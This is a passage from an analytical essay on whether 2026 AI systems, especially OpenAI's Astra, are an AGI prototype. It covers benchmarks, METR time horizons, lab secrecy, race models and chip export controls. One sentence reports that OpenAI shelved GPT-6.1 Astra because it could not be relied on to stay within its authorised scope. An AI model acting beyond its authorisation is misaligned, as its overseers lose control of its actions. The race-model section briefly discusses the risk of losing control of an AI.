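| Speed | 3% | 3% |
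| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on one, storing new long-term memories. The tests for that ability resemble ordinary office tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet by a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on parts of some other abilities. It got 4 of the 10 points for retrieval, all for producing ideas and words fluently and none for avoiding invented facts.

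The total score is a poor measure of whether a prototype exists. A prototype may be slow, but the total gives speed as much weight as reasoning, and GPT-5 lost seven points partly for being slow at tasks such as drawing circles with a mouse. Without the speed tests it would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%. A total can also hide the absence of one ability behind strength in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% with no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

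Taking the lowest score instead of the sum would be too strict, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero even though GPT-5 can do far more. It would also be too strict for people such as Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of each side of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of new events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, but he could not live independently. An LLM is in a similar position, because it has already learned for a long time but has little ability to learn more.

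Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider large context windows and searchable notes a full substitute for memory. They think such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions," fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Brockman, by contrast, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system learns from its user and adapts.

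Brockman is right in principle about a prototype, since the harness is part of the machine. But that only means the examiner should test the whole machine. If a system with notes can apply last week's accounting standard to a balance sheet it has never seen, it should get the points, however it does it.

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* stop at GPT-5, which came out 13 months before Astra. Astra would probably do better on some tests. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra did something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games. We can't convert results on other benchmarks into a total score, but a model that stores no long-term memories can't score above 90%, even with full marks on the other nine abilities.

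### Astra and the older tests for AGI

The AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of tests. Several came from a survey presented at its 2020 conference:

- In Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation.
- In the Lovelace Test, it has to create something that its designers cannot account for from its design.
- In Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, it enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee.
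- In the Robot Student Test, it takes university courses and earns a degree.
- In Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, it does the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay.

For the first two, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The evidence for the Imitation Game is good. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The Lovelace Test is less informative, because developers cannot fully explain most of what any large network produces.

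The Society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The lack of results doesn't mean that Astra failed. The Coffee Test needs a robot, so it covers more than cognitive tasks. The Employment Test is the most relevant of the five tests and by far the most expensive to run.

The Society also warns against crediting one model with the achievements of two. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. A builder could put both models into one prototype, but would then have to show that they work together.

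Passing any single test would not settle whether the systems of 2026 are a prototype. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. A test can also understate a capable machine's ability, as ARC Prize's Standard harness may have done with GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

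### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus prefers a list. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
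4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with as little help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help.
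10. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, the two men regard success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his text.

This reading was strict even in September, since Astra could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games within minutes, though they are much simpler than most commercial games. AI systems have since come closer to the tenth task. Claude and Alpöge wrote their proof in Lean, and according to the AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to formalise its fluid-flow proof. But formalising two famous proofs is still far from being able to formalise any proof in the literature. Progress on the seventh and eighth tasks looks slower, since Zvi wrote in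 late November that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence and that Marcus has moved the goalposts. The first objection has merit. A system must complete eight tasks to pass, and all but seven require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so hardly any human could pass. The second objection is weaker, because Marcus made the bet nearly two years before Huang's post, and the definition he later co-signed does not count GPT-5 as AGI either. The list is a fair test of whether AI has matched humanity's best work across many fields, but a prototype could fail it.

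### How much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol

Brockman and Huang both tied the arrival of AGI to one model, Astra, so it matters how much Astra differs from its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI reports large gains on some office work. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows that span several applications, compared with 18.1% for Sol. The score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, rose only from 53.6% to 59.3%. Business Standard reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, and the average time per task fell from 75 minutes to about 40.

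Outside testers saw less change. Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its Intelligence Index, behind 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra fell in Artificial Analysis's ranking for GDPval-AA, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol in customer support and scientific programming. Astra used about 70% fewer tokens on software engineering but cost about 75% more per task across the Intelligence Index. Rankings on the index depend on which tests it includes. Artificial Analysis changed the mix four days after the launch, and Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on the new version.

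OpenAI's own figures also changed. Live Science reports that the company cut Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that Astra's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the test behind that rate.

Astra could still be AGI, but September 3 would be an odd date for AGI's arrival. If Sol was roughly as capable on general tasks, anyone who counts Astra as AGI has to explain why Sol did not qualify.

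### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks consist of separate short tasks, whereas jobs go on for weeks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

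METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, before a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours, or two full working days, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These figures measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

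This trend is some of the best evidence that LLMs are moving from answering questions towards doing jobs, but a success rate of 50% would get most employees dismissed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested a simple way to estimate other rates. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task is

0.5^(*t* / *h*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, the chance of completing a 40-hour week of connected work is 18%. The model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to about 14 minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, and a model that can check its own work may do better.

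METR's tasks come mostly from programming and related technical work, and a program can usually score them. Results on them are weak evidence of how well a system would do a job that depends on persuading colleagues. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length, so even a very large advance would be hard to measure on this scale.

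### Three standards, three verdicts

By the standard of broad competence, the systems of 2026 are a prototype. ChatGPT already reached the "Emerging" level of Google DeepMind's scale in 2023, and Astra writes software, checks proofs and works through office documents at a far higher level. Astra has weaknesses in memory and consistency, but the definition allows a prototype to be uneven. Forrester's phrase "just barely competent" fits this standard, as does the term "Proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026). The component argument is right about this kind of prototype, because the available chips, text and training methods were enough to build one.

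The systems of 2026 are not yet a prototype, because the published results do not show that any of them can finish paid work across most occupations. A prototype may do the work at a loss, but it has to finish it. Business Standard points out that the charter's definition requires a system to do most kinds of valuable work without a person directing every step. Astra fails more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench. OpenAI could not rely on Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to stay within its authorised scope, and shelved its release. Goldstuck suggests that OpenAI could have offered a small demonstration by letting Astra run its own press briefing and answer the reporters' questions.

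The verdict is least certain on Voss's standard, human-like learning. Within a single game, Astra learned new rules in fewer moves than a typical person. Brockman told Stratechery that many of the instructions OpenAI's staff had written to teach its models the company's way of working now make Astra perform worse. If so, Astra needs less help from people to adapt to a task, but this is the company's own account.

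The learning has not yet been shown to last. ynet reports that Astra's context window holds about 1.05 million tokens, or nearly 800,000 words. If an office clerk reads and hears 20,000 words a day, a system doing the same job would fill the window in about 40 working days. After that, it would need lasting learning, which researchers have so far shown only in small experiments. By Voss's standard, then, the systems of 2026 contain important parts of a prototype but are not yet one.

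## How secrecy between laboratories might cause delay

The ideas behind lasting learning may already exist, but in different laboratories. Suppose one company has found a way to update a model's weights without erasing old skills, another has found a way to teach a model a skill from five examples, and both treat their methods as trade secrets. Every building block would then exist somewhere, as the component argument holds, but nobody could assemble the prototype.

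### What secrecy costs and what it pays for

Secrecy leads laboratories to duplicate work. One laboratory may spend months on a problem that another has already solved, or on a design that another has already seen fail. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking claims. If a company announces that its model keeps learning while in use but does not explain how, its rivals may ignore a real discovery or spend a year trying to reproduce an effect that does not exist.

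The main argument on the other side is that secrecy helps fund research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, traces this argument to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. An idea can be expensive to find but cheap to copy. If rivals can use it as soon as its inventor has it, the inventor earns little, and investors pay for less research. A company that keeps its method secret for a while can charge more for its product and spend the profit on developing the next idea.

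Bostrom points out that some incentives would survive in an open system. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even after publishing. A company that does original research also keeps its staff skilled enough to understand other people's. Some companies sell products that new ideas make more valuable. NVIDIA, for example, profits when somebody else's discovery increases demand for chips. Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory can more easily hire the best young people.

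He cannot say whether a rule forcing every developer to be more open would reduce investment by more than it saved in duplicated work. If a single laboratory chose to be more open about its basic research, he thinks progress would probably speed up. He is not certain even of this, and cites an economic model in which free ideas drive out so much commercial research that growth slows. In either case, he expects a small increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

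Secrecy also affects who can build a prototype. If all development is secret, each group has to make every necessary discovery itself, so Bostrom expects a group twice as large to have more than twice the chance of finishing first. A small group has a better chance if everyone publishes, because it only has to add the last idea. Publication helps small groups most if there is already a hardware overhang, since they could then rent enough computing power to use that idea.

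### An illustration with two laboratories

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much delay duplication could cause. Suppose a prototype needs four ideas, which researchers have to find in order because each builds on the one before. Two laboratories are looking for them, and each finds its next idea at random, at an average rate of one a year. Either laboratory alone would need four years on average.

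With full sharing, both laboratories always work on the same idea and find it at a combined rate of two a year. Each idea takes half a year on average, so the prototype takes

4 × ½ = 2.0 years

With complete secrecy, each laboratory has to find all four ideas itself, and the prototype arrives when one of them finishes. The two still make two discoveries a year between them, but some discoveries repeat what the other laboratory already has. Each discovery is equally likely to come from either side, so the race works like a best-of-seven series between two equal teams, which ends when one team has four wins. Such a series lasts four games with probability 1/8, five with probability 1/4, and six or seven with probability 5/16 each. Its average length is

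4 × 1/8 + 5 × 1/4 + 6 × 5/16 + 7 × 5/16 = 5.81 games

At two discoveries a year, 5.81 discoveries take 2.9 years. By then, the losing laboratory has made 1.81 of those discoveries on average, and they have contributed nothing to the prototype.

Now suppose that each idea leaks four months after somebody first finds it. The first idea takes half a year, as before. After that, the laboratory that found it has the next problem to itself for a third of a year. The chance that it is still searching when the idea leaks is e^(−1/3), or 72%, and its average search time within those four months is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 years. If it is still searching, both laboratories then work on the problem and need another half year on average, which adds 0.72 × ½ = 0.36 years. Each of the last three ideas therefore takes 0.64 years, and the total is

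0.5 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.4 years

This is an upper limit, because the other laboratory may find an idea for itself before it leaks.

| Arrangement | Expected time to a prototype | Delay compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 2.0 years | None |
| Each idea leaks after four months | At most 2.4 years | At most 5 months |
| Complete secrecy | 2.9 years | 11 months |

The same model gives a rough estimate of the speedup that Schumpeter's argument requires. Complete secrecy would cause no overall delay if the money it attracted made both laboratories 45% faster. If ideas leaked after four months, a speedup of about 25% would be enough.

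Complete secrecy becomes more wasteful as the number of laboratories grows. Ten equal laboratories would need 0.4 years with full sharing but about 1.6 years with none. Leaks limit the delay, however many laboratories there are. An idea that becomes known after four months delays the next one by less than four months, however hard the next one is to find.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the inequalities between laboratories and the fact that a new idea is of little use until somebody has trained an AI system with it, which takes months and many chips. The model also assumes that either laboratory could eventually find every idea. If one idea needs expertise that only one of them has, complete secrecy could block the other indefinitely. Full sharing could also be less useful than the model suggests, because laboratories that share everything may all adopt the same fashionable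 approach, while isolated teams may explore a wider range of designs.

### What the laboratories stopped publishing

When Bostrom was writing, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware and compute used to train it, and the training data and method. The company cited competition and safety.

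Google DeepMind reportedly also began vetting its research papers more strictly. The Financial Times described the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists at the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and quote a researcher who said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

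The newspaper's sources also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as Sherwood News reports in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. All of these claims come from one newspaper's unnamed sources. If they are right, outsiders get too favourable a picture of Google's models from the published papers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the team revised its indicators and added companies that disclose little. But companies that had appeared the year before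 also did worse. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, and the two dropped from the top to the bottom of the six companies scored in every edition.

Academic AI research, by contrast, has become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used an LLM to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers that gave at least five of seven kinds of detail that help others repeat the work rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. The number of papers from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined, and the study suggests that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

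Companies still take part in the conferences, however. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, and that the share has fallen by only about a seventh since then. A researcher outside the large companies therefore has more published code and data to work with than ten years ago, but fewer details of how the strongest models were made.

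### How knowledge spreads anyway

Trade secrets in AI do not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), they spread when researchers change employers, gossip with friends at other companies, or work out a rival's method from public information. Rivals also learn from a successful product that a problem has a solution, so they can invest in finding it with much less risk.

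DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example of how secrecy can delay other researchers. After DeepMind revealed its results in late 2020, outsiders knew only the broad outline of the design. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Their paper and DeepMind's full description came out on the same day. DeepMind's secrecy gave the academics months of extra work, but it did not stop them from achieving most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

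OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and several other laboratories had similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its version with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only two weeks to produce its own version. But Reuters had reported on an early form of OpenAI's project, then called Q*, in November 2023, so other laboratories may have gone without the method for a year or more.

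Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, a laboratory has a rival's model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion were enough for DeepSeek to transfer much of its own reasoning model's ability to smaller models.

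Since secrets spread so quickly, they should explain little of the difference between the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90% of the leading models' performance to compute. Company-specific methods mattered more for small models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

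Mertens and colleagues also found differences of more than 40-fold between models from the same company. A company has access to all its own secrets, so factors such as specialisation and luck must matter too. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models were released, and cover improvements to LLMs, so they can't be used to estimate how much a secret would matter if it were the missing idea.

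### What the open-weight lag measures

The usual measure of how fast rivals catch up is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models of any kind. Epoch AI calculated this lag in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model has to score higher than the older model, rather than close enough that the difference could be chance.

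Other evidence suggests a somewhat longer lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Companies also do not always release their best models, and the index cannot include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

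A company can share a model without giving up its lead, as OpenAI did in August 2025. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on the index. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which scores 150, without releasing its weights.

The lag between laboratories measures how long followers take to catch up with the leader. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this a backward-looking gap, because it is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. It cannot measure how much faster the leader would have moved if everyone had shared their work. If openness would produce a prototype in 2028 and secrecy would produce one in 2031, followers could be four months behind the leader in both cases, even though secrecy had delayed the prototype by three years.

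Followers also copy only what they can see working, so when a researcher drops a design because it looks mediocre on a small network, rivals have nothing to copy. Someone at another company might have the idea that would complete the design but never hear of the experiment. Discoveries lost in this way would not affect the open-weight lag, and nobody has a good way to count them.

### Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI

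François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made the best-known estimate of the delay. In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", as quoted by Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. His reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about ChatGPT had drawn money and talent away from other approaches and into LLMs, which he considered a dead end.

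He offered the number in conversation, without a calculation. His claim is a forecast that research would stay closed and concentrated on LLMs, because ChatGPT had been out for only about 18 months. Even if all other research had stopped on the day of its release, the world would have lost only about 18 months of it.

Secrecy alone is unlikely to cause a five-year delay if ideas keep leaking as quickly as they have so far. An idea hidden for four months delays the next one by less than four months, so a five-year delay would take more than 15 such ideas in a row. If each stayed hidden for a year, it would take more than five. That is possible, but the field has had few ideas of that importance in a decade. A much longer delay would require ideas that never leaked.

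Progress since the interview also counts against the first half of the claim. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. OpenAI developed the method for reasoning at length in secret, but its rivals soon had it too. In December 2024, six months after the interview, Chollet wrote that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had. He can fairly reply that open publication might have brought the same advance sooner.

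There is better evidence for his point about money and talent. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies which found that AI research, especially in industry, was narrowing to a few tasks and methods. But one of the main studies, by Joel Klinger and colleagues, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have sped up the narrowing but did not start it.

Other approaches now have far more money than they did in 2024. The 29 new laboratories that The Economist counted have raised $23 billion in two years. Sutskever and LeCun both run companies looking for something beyond today's LLMs, and Chollet and Mike Knoop started another, Ndea, in 2025. Investors provided some of this money only because LLMs had made them interested in AI. If other approaches' share of funding fell from a half to a tenth while total funding grew tenfold, they would still receive twice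 as much as before.

Talent is harder to increase than money because researchers take years to train. A student who spends a doctorate on LLMs may never learn much about the alternatives. The $23 billion is less than a twentieth of the planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and some of it went to laboratories that work on LLMs.

Whether this half of the claim is true depends mainly on whether lasting learning can be added to an LLM. If it can, OpenAI brought the prototype closer by showing that the approach was worth funding. If it needs a different kind of system, some of the best researchers of the past few years have been working on the wrong problem, and Chollet's lower estimate of a five-year delay becomes more plausible. The new laboratories have not yet produced a system that would settle the question.

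### Hidden training details

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out what is limiting progress. When a new model does better than the last one, the company usually publishes the score but not the compute, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the gain came from a better method or from more compute and data. A gain that took ten times the compute is evidence that resources were the limit, while a gain with no increase in compute is evidence for a new idea.

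Epoch AI lists GPT-5 with a training compute of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released less than six months later, comes within two points of GPT-5 on the index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. The difference may reflect a large improvement in method, but the figure for GPT-5 may also be wrong, and Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. If Moonshot did so for this model, Kimi's total omits computation done on Anthropic's chips that contributed to its score.

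Hidden training data cause the same difficulty for tests of learning. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's quick success on the ARC-AGI-3 games came from learning and how much came from practice on similar games. OpenAI could settle this by saying which kinds of game were in the training data, without revealing how it trains its models.

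## Rivalry between companies and between states

Competition leads laboratories to keep secrets, and it affects how much they spend, how careful they are and which chips they can buy. Some of these effects bring a first prototype closer, and others delay it.

### Money that competition attracts

A company with no rivals can put off an expensive training run for a year and lose little. But a company with a rival four months behind could lose its customers during that delay, so it has a strong reason to spend now.

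The sequencing of the human genome is a well-documented case of rivalry speeding up research. The public project planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would finish in three years, and within months the public project moved its deadline to 2003, which it met. But researchers already knew how to sequence DNA, so more money could speed up the work. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, extra money helps only to the extent that it funds the search for that idea.

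Competition can also redirect resources without adding any. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. And a company that falls far behind may stop trying, a possibility economists have studied since the 1980s.

### Why rivals cut precautions

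*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

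A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, and no team has any idea how capable anyone is, including itself. All five choose the same safety level, so each wins one time in five. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 has to weigh two effects:

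- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005. A win is worth *s* to it and a loss is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005 × *s*.
- In the one case in five where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002.

A team gains by cutting precautions whenever its safety level, *s*, is above 0.4. The teams therefore settle at 0.4, and the winner causes a disaster 60% of the time. With only two teams, the loss from cutting precautions is 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, which is always at least as large as the gain, so both choose complete safety. A team in a crowded race has less to lose by being reckless because it probably would not have won anyway.

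The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same values of *e* and *μ*:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak has to take risks to win. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can be sure of winning only with a safety level of 0.3 or lower, since at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by dropping precautions. Adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

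Rivalry may be more hostile between states than between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind a rival country. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that laggards take risks. People in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led to more unsafe choices. The game was highly simplified and the finding was exploratory, so it is only a hint about how a laboratory's managers would behave.

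Armstrong and his co-authors' model does not include time, so it gives no estimate of how much racing would change the arrival date of the first AI. Racing should bring that date forward if skipping precautions saves time, but precautions do not always slow development. Training on human ratings, which researchers developed partly to make AI safer, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. In the model, disasters happen only after the first AI exists, too late to delay a prototype, but real accidents can happen during development and stop the work.

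### How much a race might save

In Gan's model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the same research effort for all three.

Gan's model produced only the figure of 69. He took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in his model so that the laboratories in it would race at that speed. The scenario also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The laboratories would accept a slower common pace mainly because a catastrophe would destroy their future profits. The period he models probably comes after a first prototype, which may be much less dangerous to build. With less danger to avoid, laboratories would have less reason to slow down together,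 so racing would save less time.

In this model, the time also falls as the number of competing laboratories rises, from about 28 months with two to 18 with three and under 15 with four or five.

In the earlier example of two laboratories, sharing ideas shortened the wait for a prototype. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding immediately slow down to the pace of the common rule, since none can get ahead. The results differ because the earlier example kept the laboratories' effort fixed, whereas Gan lets them choose it. Full openness could therefore delay a prototype if fear of losing drives the laboratories' spending.

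Knowledge of a rival's progress can also help companies slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leader's AI gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader stops to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival can respond.

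Armstrong and his co-authors found, by contrast, that more information raises the risk, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and cannot react later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, provided they find out. Their model is closer to the situation of laboratories, which compete for years, though it leaves out differences in how badly each firm wants to win.

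### Chips and people divided between projects

Secrecy may lead rival projects to duplicate work, and rivalry also divides the available resources between them. Whether this division delays a prototype depends on how much computation the prototype needs. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 200 days on Colossus 2 but 100 days on two such clusters working together perfectly, so keeping the clusters separate would add 100 days. It would add 2.7 years to a run of 10²⁹ FLOP and five days to one of Grok 4's size.

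A similar argument applies to people. If two specialists could solve a problem only by working together, but worked for different companies, doubling their salaries would not help. No one has a good estimate of how often this happens.

### Export controls on AI chips

A government can also try to slow another country's developers. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, then relaxed the rules in January 2026 for NVIDIA's H200, which is two generations older than Rubin, and for similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the terms. Officials now consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity a company ships to US customers for domestic use, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Eligible H200s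 that pass through the United States on the way to China also face a 25% tariff.

These rules covered chips that entered China, but Chinese companies could still rent newer ones in data centres abroad. BIS, the US agency that administers the controls, issued a rule to close this gap, which took effect on November 19 (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

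The rule also covers some chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need permission if it later uses them to serve such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US companies there.

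The rule's limit equals the peak speed of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a fifth of that speed, 750 chips would take about two years to train a model of GPT-4's size and 39 days to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of the simple human-lifetime calculation. The rule can therefore hold back a developer who trains LLMs in the usual way, but would hardly affect one who had found a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

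### What reached China

Far fewer chips have reached China than the licences allow. By May 11, US officials had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that NVIDIA and AMD had asked to sell them, according to *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

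Sales then picked up. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports.

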